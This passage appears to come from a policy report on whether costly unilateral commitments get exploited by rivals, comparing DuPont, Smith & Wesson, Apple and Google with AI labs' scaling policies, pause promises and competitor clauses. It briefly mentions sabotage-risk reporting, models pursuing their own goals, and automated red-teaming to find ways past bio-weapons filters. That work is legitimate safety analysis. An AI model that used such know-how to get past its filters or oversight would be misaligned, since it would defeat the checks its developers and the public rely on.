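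DuPont also gave rivals little chance to take its customers. The treaty already limited their production. DuPont's announcement had no timetable, as the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* pointed out, so the company could keep selling CFCs while it worked on replacements, which were at least five years away for the main uses. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* described DuPont as the leader in that work but said it faced intense foreign competition. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas said the company aimed to finish the phase-out by the turn of the century and urged all nations to ratify the treaty faster, which would have bound more of its competitors.

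American producers had done much worse a decade earlier, when the United States restricted CFCs in spray cans and Europe did not. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, gave up CFC sprays in 1975. Other brands followed, and federal agencies then proposed to phase out most of the rest. European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market as a result. The Europeans clearly gained from American restraint, but that restraint came from customers and regulators rather than from DuPont's pledge.

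After DuPont's announcement showed that a phase-out was feasible, the demands grew, a little like a ratchet. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits that producers could make as CFCs became scarce, and limited some substitutes. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning without waiting for DuPont's replacement, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. But DuPont itself urged the government in 1991 to speed up the phase-out, and moved its own deadline up to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). DuPont's American competitors faced the same taxes and bans.

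### Smith & Wesson's deal with the government

In early 2000, Smith & Wesson was the largest gun maker in the United States and faced more than 30 lawsuits, many from cities seeking compensation for the costs of gun violence. The federal housing department was threatening another on behalf of 3,191 public housing authorities. According to Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, which draws heavily on the memoir of then housing secretary Andrew Cuomo, Cuomo's staff called five manufacturers and at first none responded. Smith & Wesson's chief executive, Ed Shultz, eventually agreed to talk if the meetings stayed secret.

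On March 17, 2000, the company promised to fit its handguns with locks and hidden second serial numbers, and not to design new guns that could take large magazines. It would spend 2 percent of its revenue on developing a gun that only an authorized user could fire, with a deadline of three years. It would also sell only through dealers who followed a code of conduct that, among other things, barred them from selling at gun shows where some sellers skipped background checks. In return, 15 cities agreed to drop the company from their suits.

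Smith & Wesson made this bargain with governments, so it was not fully unilateral. But it did not bind the company's competitors, so it exposed Smith & Wesson in much the same way as a unilateral commitment would have.

The National Rifle Association, the main American gun owners' group, condemned the deal as "a futile act of craven self-interest" (NRA (2000)), and gun owners boycotted the company. Some of the anger came from a claim that dealers would have to apply the new rules to every gun in the shop. In April, Smith & Wesson published its own reading of the agreement, saying the rules covered only its own products. The company added that the deal mostly put its existing practices in writing, according to the Violence Policy Center's disapproving *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement* (2000).

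If Smith & Wesson described its own practices accurately, keeping most of the agreement would have required little change. Customers punished the company anyway because they objected to its making any deal with the Clinton administration. This suggests that even a promise to carry on as before can expose a company to retaliation. Research on audience costs usually assumes that the audience wants the promise kept, but Smith & Wesson's customers, its most important audience, wanted it broken.

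Smith & Wesson's competitors could have joined the agreement but declined. Glock, another large manufacturer, joined the secret talks in February and left in early March. After the announcement it briefly reconsidered, partly because it didn't want to lose police contracts, and then refused on March 21. Cuomo recalls that other manufacturers decided to wait for the presidential election because they expected George W. Bush to protect them from lawsuits. Bush won, and his administration abandoned the agreement, which nobody had ever enforced. In 2005 Congress gave the whole industry broad protection from such suits, so Smith & Wesson's rivals got most of what it had sought without making any concessions.

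Smith & Wesson's sales fell by nearly 40 percent in a year, and it closed two factories, according to HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits*. Shultz had left by September 2000. In May 2001 the company's British owner, Tomkins, which had paid more than $100 million for it in 1987, sold it for $15 million. Smith & Wesson's *Quarterly Report of Small Business Issuers under Section 13 or 15(d)* breaks the price down into $5 million in cash and a $10 million note. A later Smith & Wesson filing lists another $30 million owed to Tomkins, so the $15 million price somewhat exaggerates the fall in the company's value.

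The boycott explains only part of the fall in Smith & Wesson's sales. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported in May 2001 that handgun sales had dropped across the country, perhaps because crime had fallen and fewer people wanted a gun for protection. One large shop in Georgia had lost about 20 percent of its sales in a year. If that was typical, Smith & Wesson would have sold 80 guns for every 100 it sold the year before, even without a boycott. It actually sold about 60, so the agreement would account for about half of the fall. One shop is a poor guide to a national market, but some correction for the wider decline is necessary.

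Of the four promises, this one most clearly caused harm. The lawsuits led to the agreement, but the boycott was a response to it. Rivals didn't organize the boycott, though they presumably picked up some of the customers who left. A lab whose customers saw safety rules as a political betrayal could face a similar boycott. Most business customers of AI labs have no such political loyalty and would be more likely to leave over price or quality.

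### Apple and the argument from inability

A company that can break its promise is likely to be asked to do so. Apple tried to avoid this by designing products it could not unlock. From 2014, iPhones encrypted their contents with a key that depended on the owner's passcode. Apple didn't have the passcode, and said it could no longer extract the data for the police.

The FBI tested Apple's supposed inability to unlock iPhones in 2016, when it wanted to read one used by one of two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone slowed down repeated guesses at the passcode and could erase its data after ten wrong ones. A federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would remove those protections. Apple could have done this, because an iPhone will run system software that Apple has signed, so its supposed inability was really a refusal to write the software.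 The company fought the order. In March 2016 the Justice Department dropped the case after a third party found a way into the phone, and the courts never settled whether the government could force a company to undo its own security.

Apple later strengthened protection for data stored on its servers with Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys on users' devices. Apple never holds the keys, so it cannot read the files even when it receives a lawful request (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

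In January 2025 the British government responded with a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that can require a company to keep the ability to hand over data. Companies may not reveal that they have received such a notice, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, but the Washington Post revealed this one in February. The notice covered users of the feature worldwide, according to an explainer by FIPR (2025), a British research foundation. Computer Weekly, citing a tribunal document based on assumed facts, reported that the notice covered everything people store on iCloud, whether or not they had turned the feature on.

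The digital rights group EFF (2025) wrote that Apple could either build a way in or withdraw the feature from Britain, and Apple withdrew it.

American officials then took Apple's side. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The following month the government issued a new order, reportedly limited to British users. The three judges hearing the case dismissed Apple's first legal claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). On November 19, 2026 they ruled that the tribunal could publicly confirm the existence of a notice. The government had argued that this would damage national security, but the tribunal held that anyone with a passing interest in the subject already knew of the notice (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC,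 Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

A government could order a company that holds the keys to its users' files, but refuses to use them, to hand over one person's files. An employee could do this in an hour or so, and nobody outside would notice. Apple did not hold the keys, so it could obey only by rebuilding a product or withdrawing it. Even if the newspapers had never learned of the order, British users would have seen the feature disappear and asked why. Threatening Apple over any single request would also be pointless, since it has no files it can hand over.

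It did not protect British users, though, because the government could order Apple to make access possible. After the ruling, a government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability" to help the police. Martin concludes that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing the feature. Inability therefore protects a company better than refusal when officials want particular data, but it protects much less when the law gives them power over the design. Britain had passed a law for that purpose, whereas the American government in 2016 relied on a general statute from 1789 and its authority was doubtful.

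Secrecy also made resistance harder, because a company under a secret order cannot ask its customers for help. US Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson told the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US vice president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. Apple benefited from its own government's objections, but a lab may have no comparable ally if its own government is making the demand.

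The British authorities wanted access to stored data long before Apple's new encryption feature existed, and Apple had been providing it. The feature threatened to end that access, which gave the government a reason to issue the order when it did. But the order appeared to cover all of iCloud, which suggests that officials also wanted to rule out future changes. A slower move toward encryption might therefore have provoked the same response later.

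AI labs make few safety promises as firm as Apple's Advanced Data Protection. A lab that has trained a model to refuse certain requests can usually train it to accept them, much as Apple could have written new software for the San Bernardino phone. An official who knows this will treat the refusal as a decision the lab can reverse.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's case is the closest to frontier AI and the clearest example of a rival taking the work. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and Google worked on software that analyzed drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of Google employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the company to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned the next month. Google decided not to renew the contract. Days later, on June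 7, it published a set of AI principles.

Google said that it would not design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. Google therefore gave up a vaguely defined part of the defense market and kept the rest. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that the pledge did not specify any way to enforce it.

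Palantir, a data analytics company, took over as the project's main industry partner. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces the system's growth since then. By May 2025 the Pentagon could spend more than $1 billion under Palantir's Maven contract, and the software had reportedly passed 20,000 users. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that it become a permanent program with its own budget line. American forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, so Google's departure did not keep AI out of targeting. The system used Anthropic's Claude as its language model until the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's own restrictions.

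The $1 billion does not measure what Google lost by adopting its principles. The figure is the most that the Pentagon may spend, and it covers a much larger product than the one Google was helping with. Palantir built most of that product over the next seven years, and nobody can know whether Google would have done the same. Google had also already decided to leave when it published the principles, and staff protests caused both decisions, so Palantir would still have had its opening in 2018 without the principles. They mattered afterwards, since they gave Google's employees a text to cite if managers wanted to return to weapons work.

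Google removed the pledge on February 4, 2025. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. The timing is suspicious but isn't evidence that anyone in the government demanded the change. In *Responsible AI*, Google cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead in AI and support national security. Anthropic later reasoned similarly about rivals that are "blazing ahead". Competition was enough to change both companies' positions without any threat from an official.

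By 2026 Google had agreed to supply its technology for the Pentagon's classified networks. Some researchers left over its military work. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes opposing the deal from inside for months while senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported the departure of another, Sofia Liguori, in October. These resignations probably harmed Google much less than the 2018 protests had threatened to. Only Google's staff had been able to enforce the pledge, which lasted nearly seven years, until managers were willing to face the staff's anger.

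### What the cases share, and why they are misleading

DuPont, Smith & Wesson and Google were already in trouble when they made their promises. DuPont was trying to delay a ban, Smith & Wesson to escape lawsuits, and Google to calm its own employees. As with the dirtier chemical firms that joined Responsible Care, this makes it easy to blame the promises for the effects of problems the companies already had.

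The companies also tended to keep their promises only as long as it suited them. DuPont kept its word when it expected a better business in substitutes, and Google dropped its pledge once the market it had given up looked more attractive. Apple comes closest to an exception, since it withdrew a feature in Britain rather than weaken it everywhere. But privacy is one of the things Apple sells, and a way into its encryption would have worried customers in every country. A company is much less likely to abandon a promise that supports its main product than one that competes with it. AI labs will therefore probably keep a pledge to protect customers' data more reliably than a pledge to delay a stronger model.

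All four were also large and well established when they made their commitments. Google could give up a defense contract with little effect on its income. A smaller company that depended on one government customer, or on raising money every year, would find the same loss harder to absorb.

These four companies may be remembered because journalists and historians write about promises that end in a fight, a reversal or a bankruptcy. Suppose 100 companies make costly promises and competitors or governments exploit 10 of them. If 8 of those 10 become well known, but only 4 of the other 90 do, then two thirds of the famous cases will show exploitation, although the true rate is 10 percent. Someone who judged from the famous cases would think exploitation nearly seven times as common as it is.

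The record can also understate the harm that public promises do to companies. A small company may keep an expensive promise, lose its customers and close without anyone writing about it. Others may see what happened to Smith & Wesson and never make a promise, which leaves no case to study. The surviving accounts also often come from people with a stake in them. Cuomo had a deal to defend, Greenpeace had a campaign against DuPont, and DuPont's executives told Congress that nobody had mentioned money in the week they decided to stop making CFCs.

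More famous cases would not fix this, because the same process would select them. A comparison with a company in the same position that promised nothing would help more. Glock faced the same lawsuits and election as Smith & Wesson, sold to the same kind of customers, and took part in the same talks. The most important difference was that Glock didn't sign, so comparing the two companies' sales in 2000 and 2001 would be a better measure of what the agreement cost Smith & Wesson than the price Tomkins got for selling it.

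## Pause promises and competitor clauses in lab policies

Google cited competition when it dropped its weapons pledge, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. But Anthropic acted before any rival had taken advantage of a pause. In its new policy, it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which careless rivals overtake a developer that pauses, "has not yet arisen". The policy's history is therefore weak evidence that rivals exploit pauses, although it is good evidence of what a lab fears.

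### How the promise loosened

In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements (quoted in Mowshowitz). The policy included an exception for extreme emergencies and gave the example of "a clearly bad actor" (quoted in GovAI). A competitor that was only faster and less careful would not have met that exception.

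Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent protections. It reasoned that if a rival's model already posed a serious risk to the world, another from Anthropic would add little risk. In exchange, it promised to admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and to put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

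Suppose a rival is a month away from releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, with no filter on such requests. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to hold back a comparable model until its safeguards were ready. From October 2024, it could have released the model with weaker safeguards, as long as it was open about the danger.

Other revisions gave Anthropic more room for judgment. In October 2024 it stopped tying its thresholds to tests fixed in advance. A model that passed the original autonomy tasks would now prompt more testing instead of triggering stricter safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its level 3 safeguards, Anthropic dropped the requirement that they stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, which a few dishonest employees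 would hardly affect. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just as the requirement was about to apply.

Anthropic removed the pause promise itself in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. Two weeks earlier, it had said it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed the policy's threshold for AI research ability, set at the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on sabotage risks anyway. Version 3.0 then dropped the threshold. The timing looks convenient, although Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he had started pushing for it a year before.

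Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards for future models and would lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the protections already in place but gave up a promise about models it had not yet built.

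### What worked and what didn't

Anthropic counts stronger safeguards as the policy's first success. To meet its level 3 standard, it built increasingly accurate classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky says many departments with other priorities had to cooperate on this, and that they did so because of the policy. That is plausible, but we can't observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Some other companies have built similar classifiers to check for content about biological weapons. They may have copied Anthropic, or it may be that labs would have built such classifiers even without Anthropic's policy.

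The spread of safety frameworks is Anthropic's best evidence that rivals imitate a promise instead of exploiting it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way this happens. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a promise can help a lab win talented staff over its rivals rather than leave it open to exploitation. But his account is anecdotal, and the effect would depend on whether recruits can tell if a practice is real.

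The new laws in California, New York and the European Union are of limited help. They require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which every large lab can do with modest effort. Karnofsky concedes that regulation is nowhere near requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause in specific circumstances. A commenter on his post disagreed, pointing to a European code under which companies may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. On Karnofsky's reading, the laws made Anthropic's competitors publish frameworks too, but left Anthropic alone in carrying the heavier burden of committing to such safeguards or a pause.

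Anthropic had also hoped its thresholds would create agreement about danger. If a model crossed one, the company would adopt the safeguards itself and use its test results to persuade others. But the results were too unclear to persuade anyone. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

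The federal government didn't intervene either. Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had gained little support in Washington.

The last problem was that some of the later requirements might have been impossible to meet. The think tank RAND has described a level of security that would protect a model against the most capable intelligence agencies, and says it is "currently not possible". According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. In his view, meeting the security requirements in that time would have meant pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so heavily that the effect was similar. Keeping the promise would have caused the same delay even if the lab had no competitors and nobody exploited the promise.

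How much the delay would hurt depends on the competition. Karnofsky believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity, though he declines to name them. He also thinks a pause would help them raise money and recruit. He is well placed to know, but he works for a company that earns more if it doesn't have to pause.

### When declaring a danger is expensive

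Under the old policy, Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and declaring that it had could be very costly. GovAI says this gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, which could lead it to give a misleading picture of the risk.

Suppose a lab must pause if it declares that its model has crossed a threshold, and the pause costs $1 billion. If the lab denies the crossing and later turns out to be wrong, it loses $1.5 billion in customers and reputation. When tests suggest a 50 percent chance that the model has crossed, denial has an expected cost of $750 million, which is less than the cost of the pause. Declaring is cheaper only if the chance is above two thirds. If a declaration instead led only to extra reports and monitoring, at a cost of $30 million, declaring would be cheaper whenever the chance was above 2 percent.

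These invented figures fit what happened in 2025. Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards as a precaution, without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold. It could do this because the safeguards were manageable and did not require a long pause. The incentive to deny that a model had crossed the threshold would have been much stronger at the next level.

A second test came in November 2026. The latest version of the policy, from July, has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. One way to reach it is for progress to run at double the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, if automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. If models would normally improve 9-fold in a year, measured by computing power and efficiency combined, doubling the rate means they improve 81-fold in that year.

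According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus on November 10 that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. In August it had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, the nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals, calculated from the unredacted report that the factor was 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

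Anthropic therefore declared a threshold met when it could have kept calling the decision close, as GovAI's argument would predict once a declaration had lighter consequences. But this is a single case, and companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose this kind of information. The consequences are also mild, since Anthropic's plans for this point include logging all its critical AI development, ambitious security research and systematic checks on its models' behavior, but no automatic pause. The new policy makes it easier for the company to be candid largely because admitting that a threshold has been met now commits it to less.

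### Three promises that depend on competitors

In Appendix A of the new policy, Anthropic lists three situations in which its competitors' position affects what it must do. The two strongest promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the threshold for speeding up AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose it expects to finish the model in March, its nearest rival is a year behind, and the safety argument will take five months. It should then wait until August. If it learns in June that the rival will finish in September, it may go ahead immediately, before the argument is complete.

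A rival can narrow the gap during such a delay, but Anthropic doesn't have to let the rival overtake it. This resembles the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leader can take only as much precaution as its lead allows.

**Competitors are demonstrably safe.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall level of protection and will delay until it can. Suppose two rivals have such models and outside experts have tried and failed to steal them, while Anthropic's security is weaker. Anthropic must wait until it catches up. If a third company then builds a comparable model with poor security, the condition no longer holds and Anthropic may proceed.

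If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it. This obligation does not require it to delay a model. Suppose the competitor's filter stops 99 percent of attempts to get help with biological weapons, Anthropic's stops 95 percent, and the better filter costs $20 million a year. If Anthropic could build one for the same price, it should try. If its systems are so different that the filter would cost $60 million, it has no obligation to match it.

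None of these promises to delay covers the situation Anthropic said it feared, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless. The 2023 promise did, because it required a pause regardless of what ordinary competitors were doing. Readers of version 3.0 noticed the gap, and in April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. The current text says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing, which is hardly firm enough for a rival to plan around or for the public to rely on.

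The November declaration shows how hard the conditions are to apply. Anthropic says it has met the research threshold because of the general pace of progress, but "highly capable" describes a particular model. On November 9, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Even if a future model does meet it, the duty to delay would apply only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor was close.

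### Who decides, and whether a rival could cheat

Anthropic decides whether a condition holds, and nobody outside the company has a vote. It admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgment. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on its risk reports. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report. The company then has to explain what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as a casual excuse.

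To slow Anthropic down, a rival would have to either hide its progress or exaggerate its safeguards. Hiding its progress could lead Anthropic to believe it was far ahead and spend months on its safety argument. Exaggerating its safeguards could lead Anthropic to spend time and money matching protections that didn't exist. A rival might exaggerate them in the same way as the vendors in Burnat and Davidson's model, which have good paperwork and weak protection.

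Both tricks would be difficult. A lab that hides its progress gives up publicity that would attract customers and investors, and some of its staff may talk. A rival that convincingly exaggerated its safeguards could get Anthropic to spend effort on matching them. But it could delay Anthropic's models only if Anthropic also had strong evidence about every other relevant competitor, so one secretive company would be enough to release Anthropic from its promise to delay. If there were four such competitors and Anthropic were independently 90 percent sure about each, it would be only about 66 percent sure about all four.

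A rival that hid its safeguards or exaggerated its progress would instead free Anthropic to go faster. It would not do this to exploit the promise, but it might boast to investors or keep its security arrangements secret for ordinary reasons. Anthropic would then have an excuse to proceed and a commercial interest in believing the boast. The conditions require Anthropic to delay only when there is clear or strong evidence, so uncertainty usually lets it proceed.

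The appendix is therefore hard to exploit but also unlikely to restrain Anthropic much. It may still reassure a careful competitor, which can invest in safety knowing that Anthropic intends to match it. Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and says that solving the coordination problem would need a different kind of mechanism.

### Competitor clauses at other labs

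OpenAI added its own escape clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise. The clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI says it will confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the reduction, and check that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it will keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

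OpenAI's clause is harder to trigger by accident than Anthropic's 2024 version, which applied as soon as a rival was about to pass a threshold. A rival can't trigger OpenAI's clause by boasting about an unreleased model, but any developer that releases a dangerous system could, even one with few customers. Suppose OpenAI normally blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests and a careless competitor blocks 50 percent. OpenAI could drop to 90 percent and still be more protective than the competitor, if it judged that the extra harm would be small.

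Other labs' promises depended on their competitors in less obvious ways. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. Under Meta's framework of the same month, a model counted as dangerous if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a Meta model would not meet that test if a rival's model already gave attackers the same help. xAI's August 2025 framework allowed it to release a risky model if the expected benefits outweighed the risks, for example because the model would help cyber defenders more than attackers.

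| Policy | How other developers, or expected benefits, affect what the lab does |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | May relax in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor close to causing catastrophe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | May relax if another developer passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May not adopt its own measures unless others adopt similar ones |
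| Meta, February 2025 | Counts only dangers that its own model uniquely creates |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May relax if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| xAI, August 2025 | May release a risky model if the expected benefits are greater |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Must do more if it is clearly ahead or if all relevant competitors are demonstrably safe |

These clauses protect a lab from being undercut, but they also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If one company releases a dangerous model, a second may relax its safeguards because of the first, and a third because of the second. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far its standards could fall, whereas a lab that only compares the risks with and without its own model has no such limit.

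Researchers at GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's policy rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If one does, that alone won't prove that Anthropic caused it, since most competitor clauses are older than the rewrite.

Anthropic's later changes strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it narrowed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 had covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams, whereas the later text covers models that can replace the rare experts such teams would otherwise have to recruit. In July it promised to show fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

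Anthropic also replaced part of the old promise with a public list of safety goals, which it describes as ambitious but not binding. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic finished one of them in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system that could find ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward program combined. This suggests that a lab can do useful safety work without promising to stop if it fails, although Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

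### Whether the promise ever bound Anthropic

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that the policy was always open to revision, noting that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. GovAI agrees that this escape clause made all the old commitments conditional in principle, and says it had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But it adds that the company gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct that impression.

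Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

Habryka's main written example is a reply by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, to a critic who had complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger said the conditions were very clear, quoted the pause commitment and said the critic could not have read it. After the 2026 rewrite, Hubinger defended the reply, saying he had claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

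The text supports Hubinger's narrow claim, but a line that the company can move at any time is not much of a commitment. In Schelling's example, the house buyer's bet works because he can't cancel it. Someone deciding whether to trust or work for Anthropic needed to know whether the company would actually stop, so Hubinger's distinction would have been of little help. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 the probability was about zero.

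Habryka doesn't think Anthropic should have kept the promise. He calls the old policy unworkable, says the company should never have published it, and thinks pausing because of it would have looked like self-sabotage. But he wants people to hold Anthropic responsible for breaking its word. Mowshowitz takes a similar view and credits the company for admitting the change before it had to break the promise in practice. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, says that the company misjudged how the political environment would develop, and that the new commitments still carry some weight because outsiders can check more of them.

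The two sides also disagree about who, if anyone, lost out. Mowshowitz says people relied on the promise when deciding whether to support Anthropic. Karnofsky accepts that this is probably partly true, but is surprised at how few specific examples he has seen. If Mowshowitz is right, the promise benefited Anthropic by winning it goodwill and perhaps staff, and the people who had believed it lost out when the company changed its mind.

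Karnofsky describes changing the promise as a long and difficult process, which took a year from his first push to the new policy. That is some evidence that Anthropic felt bound by its promise, although not enough to keep it once doing so risked a pause of several years.

### The November 2026 proposals for shared limits

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that the leading labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that people need limits on superintelligence to keep control of their future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities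 improved.

Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". OpenAI attached no test or stopping point to this apparently unilateral commitment, so a rival could not work out when OpenAI would stop. The limits would depend on an agreement, and a lab that joined it would give up less to its competitors than one that paused alone, provided that the others joined too and that everyone could check compliance.

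Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measure for checking such limits. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones.

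Predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable, though. Labs also use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. This can make the model much better at those tasks without lowering its perplexity.

Suppose two labs agree to stop at the same perplexity. One stops improving its model, while the other spends six months using reinforcement learning to make its model better at programming and research. Both have kept the agreement, but the second lab now has a much more capable model. A joint limit based on a poor measure would therefore leave a careful lab exposed, much as a unilateral promise would. Restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model also depends on each firm being able to see what the other is doing.

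Amodei published his own plan on the same day as OpenAI. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow it down through legislation. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but again does not say what evidence would persuade it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power, because a lab could end a pause sooner by building better safeguards. Amodei would give a federal agency the power to decide when a pause is necessary. Every American lab would then have to stop at the same point, and none could gain by ignoring it, though labs in other countries still could.

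## When labs held back: what rivals and users did

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it had to keep it, so nobody saw how rivals would have used the time. Labs have held models back or halted training on other occasions, but mostly without having promised to. These cases are therefore better evidence of what a lab loses by delaying than of whether others exploit a promise.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

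In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually plausible text, but withheld the full version, citing the danger of disinformation and spam. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and in November the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Before that final release, two researchers from Brown University published their own model of the same size in August, which they said took about $50,000 worth of computing power, and the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger one in September.

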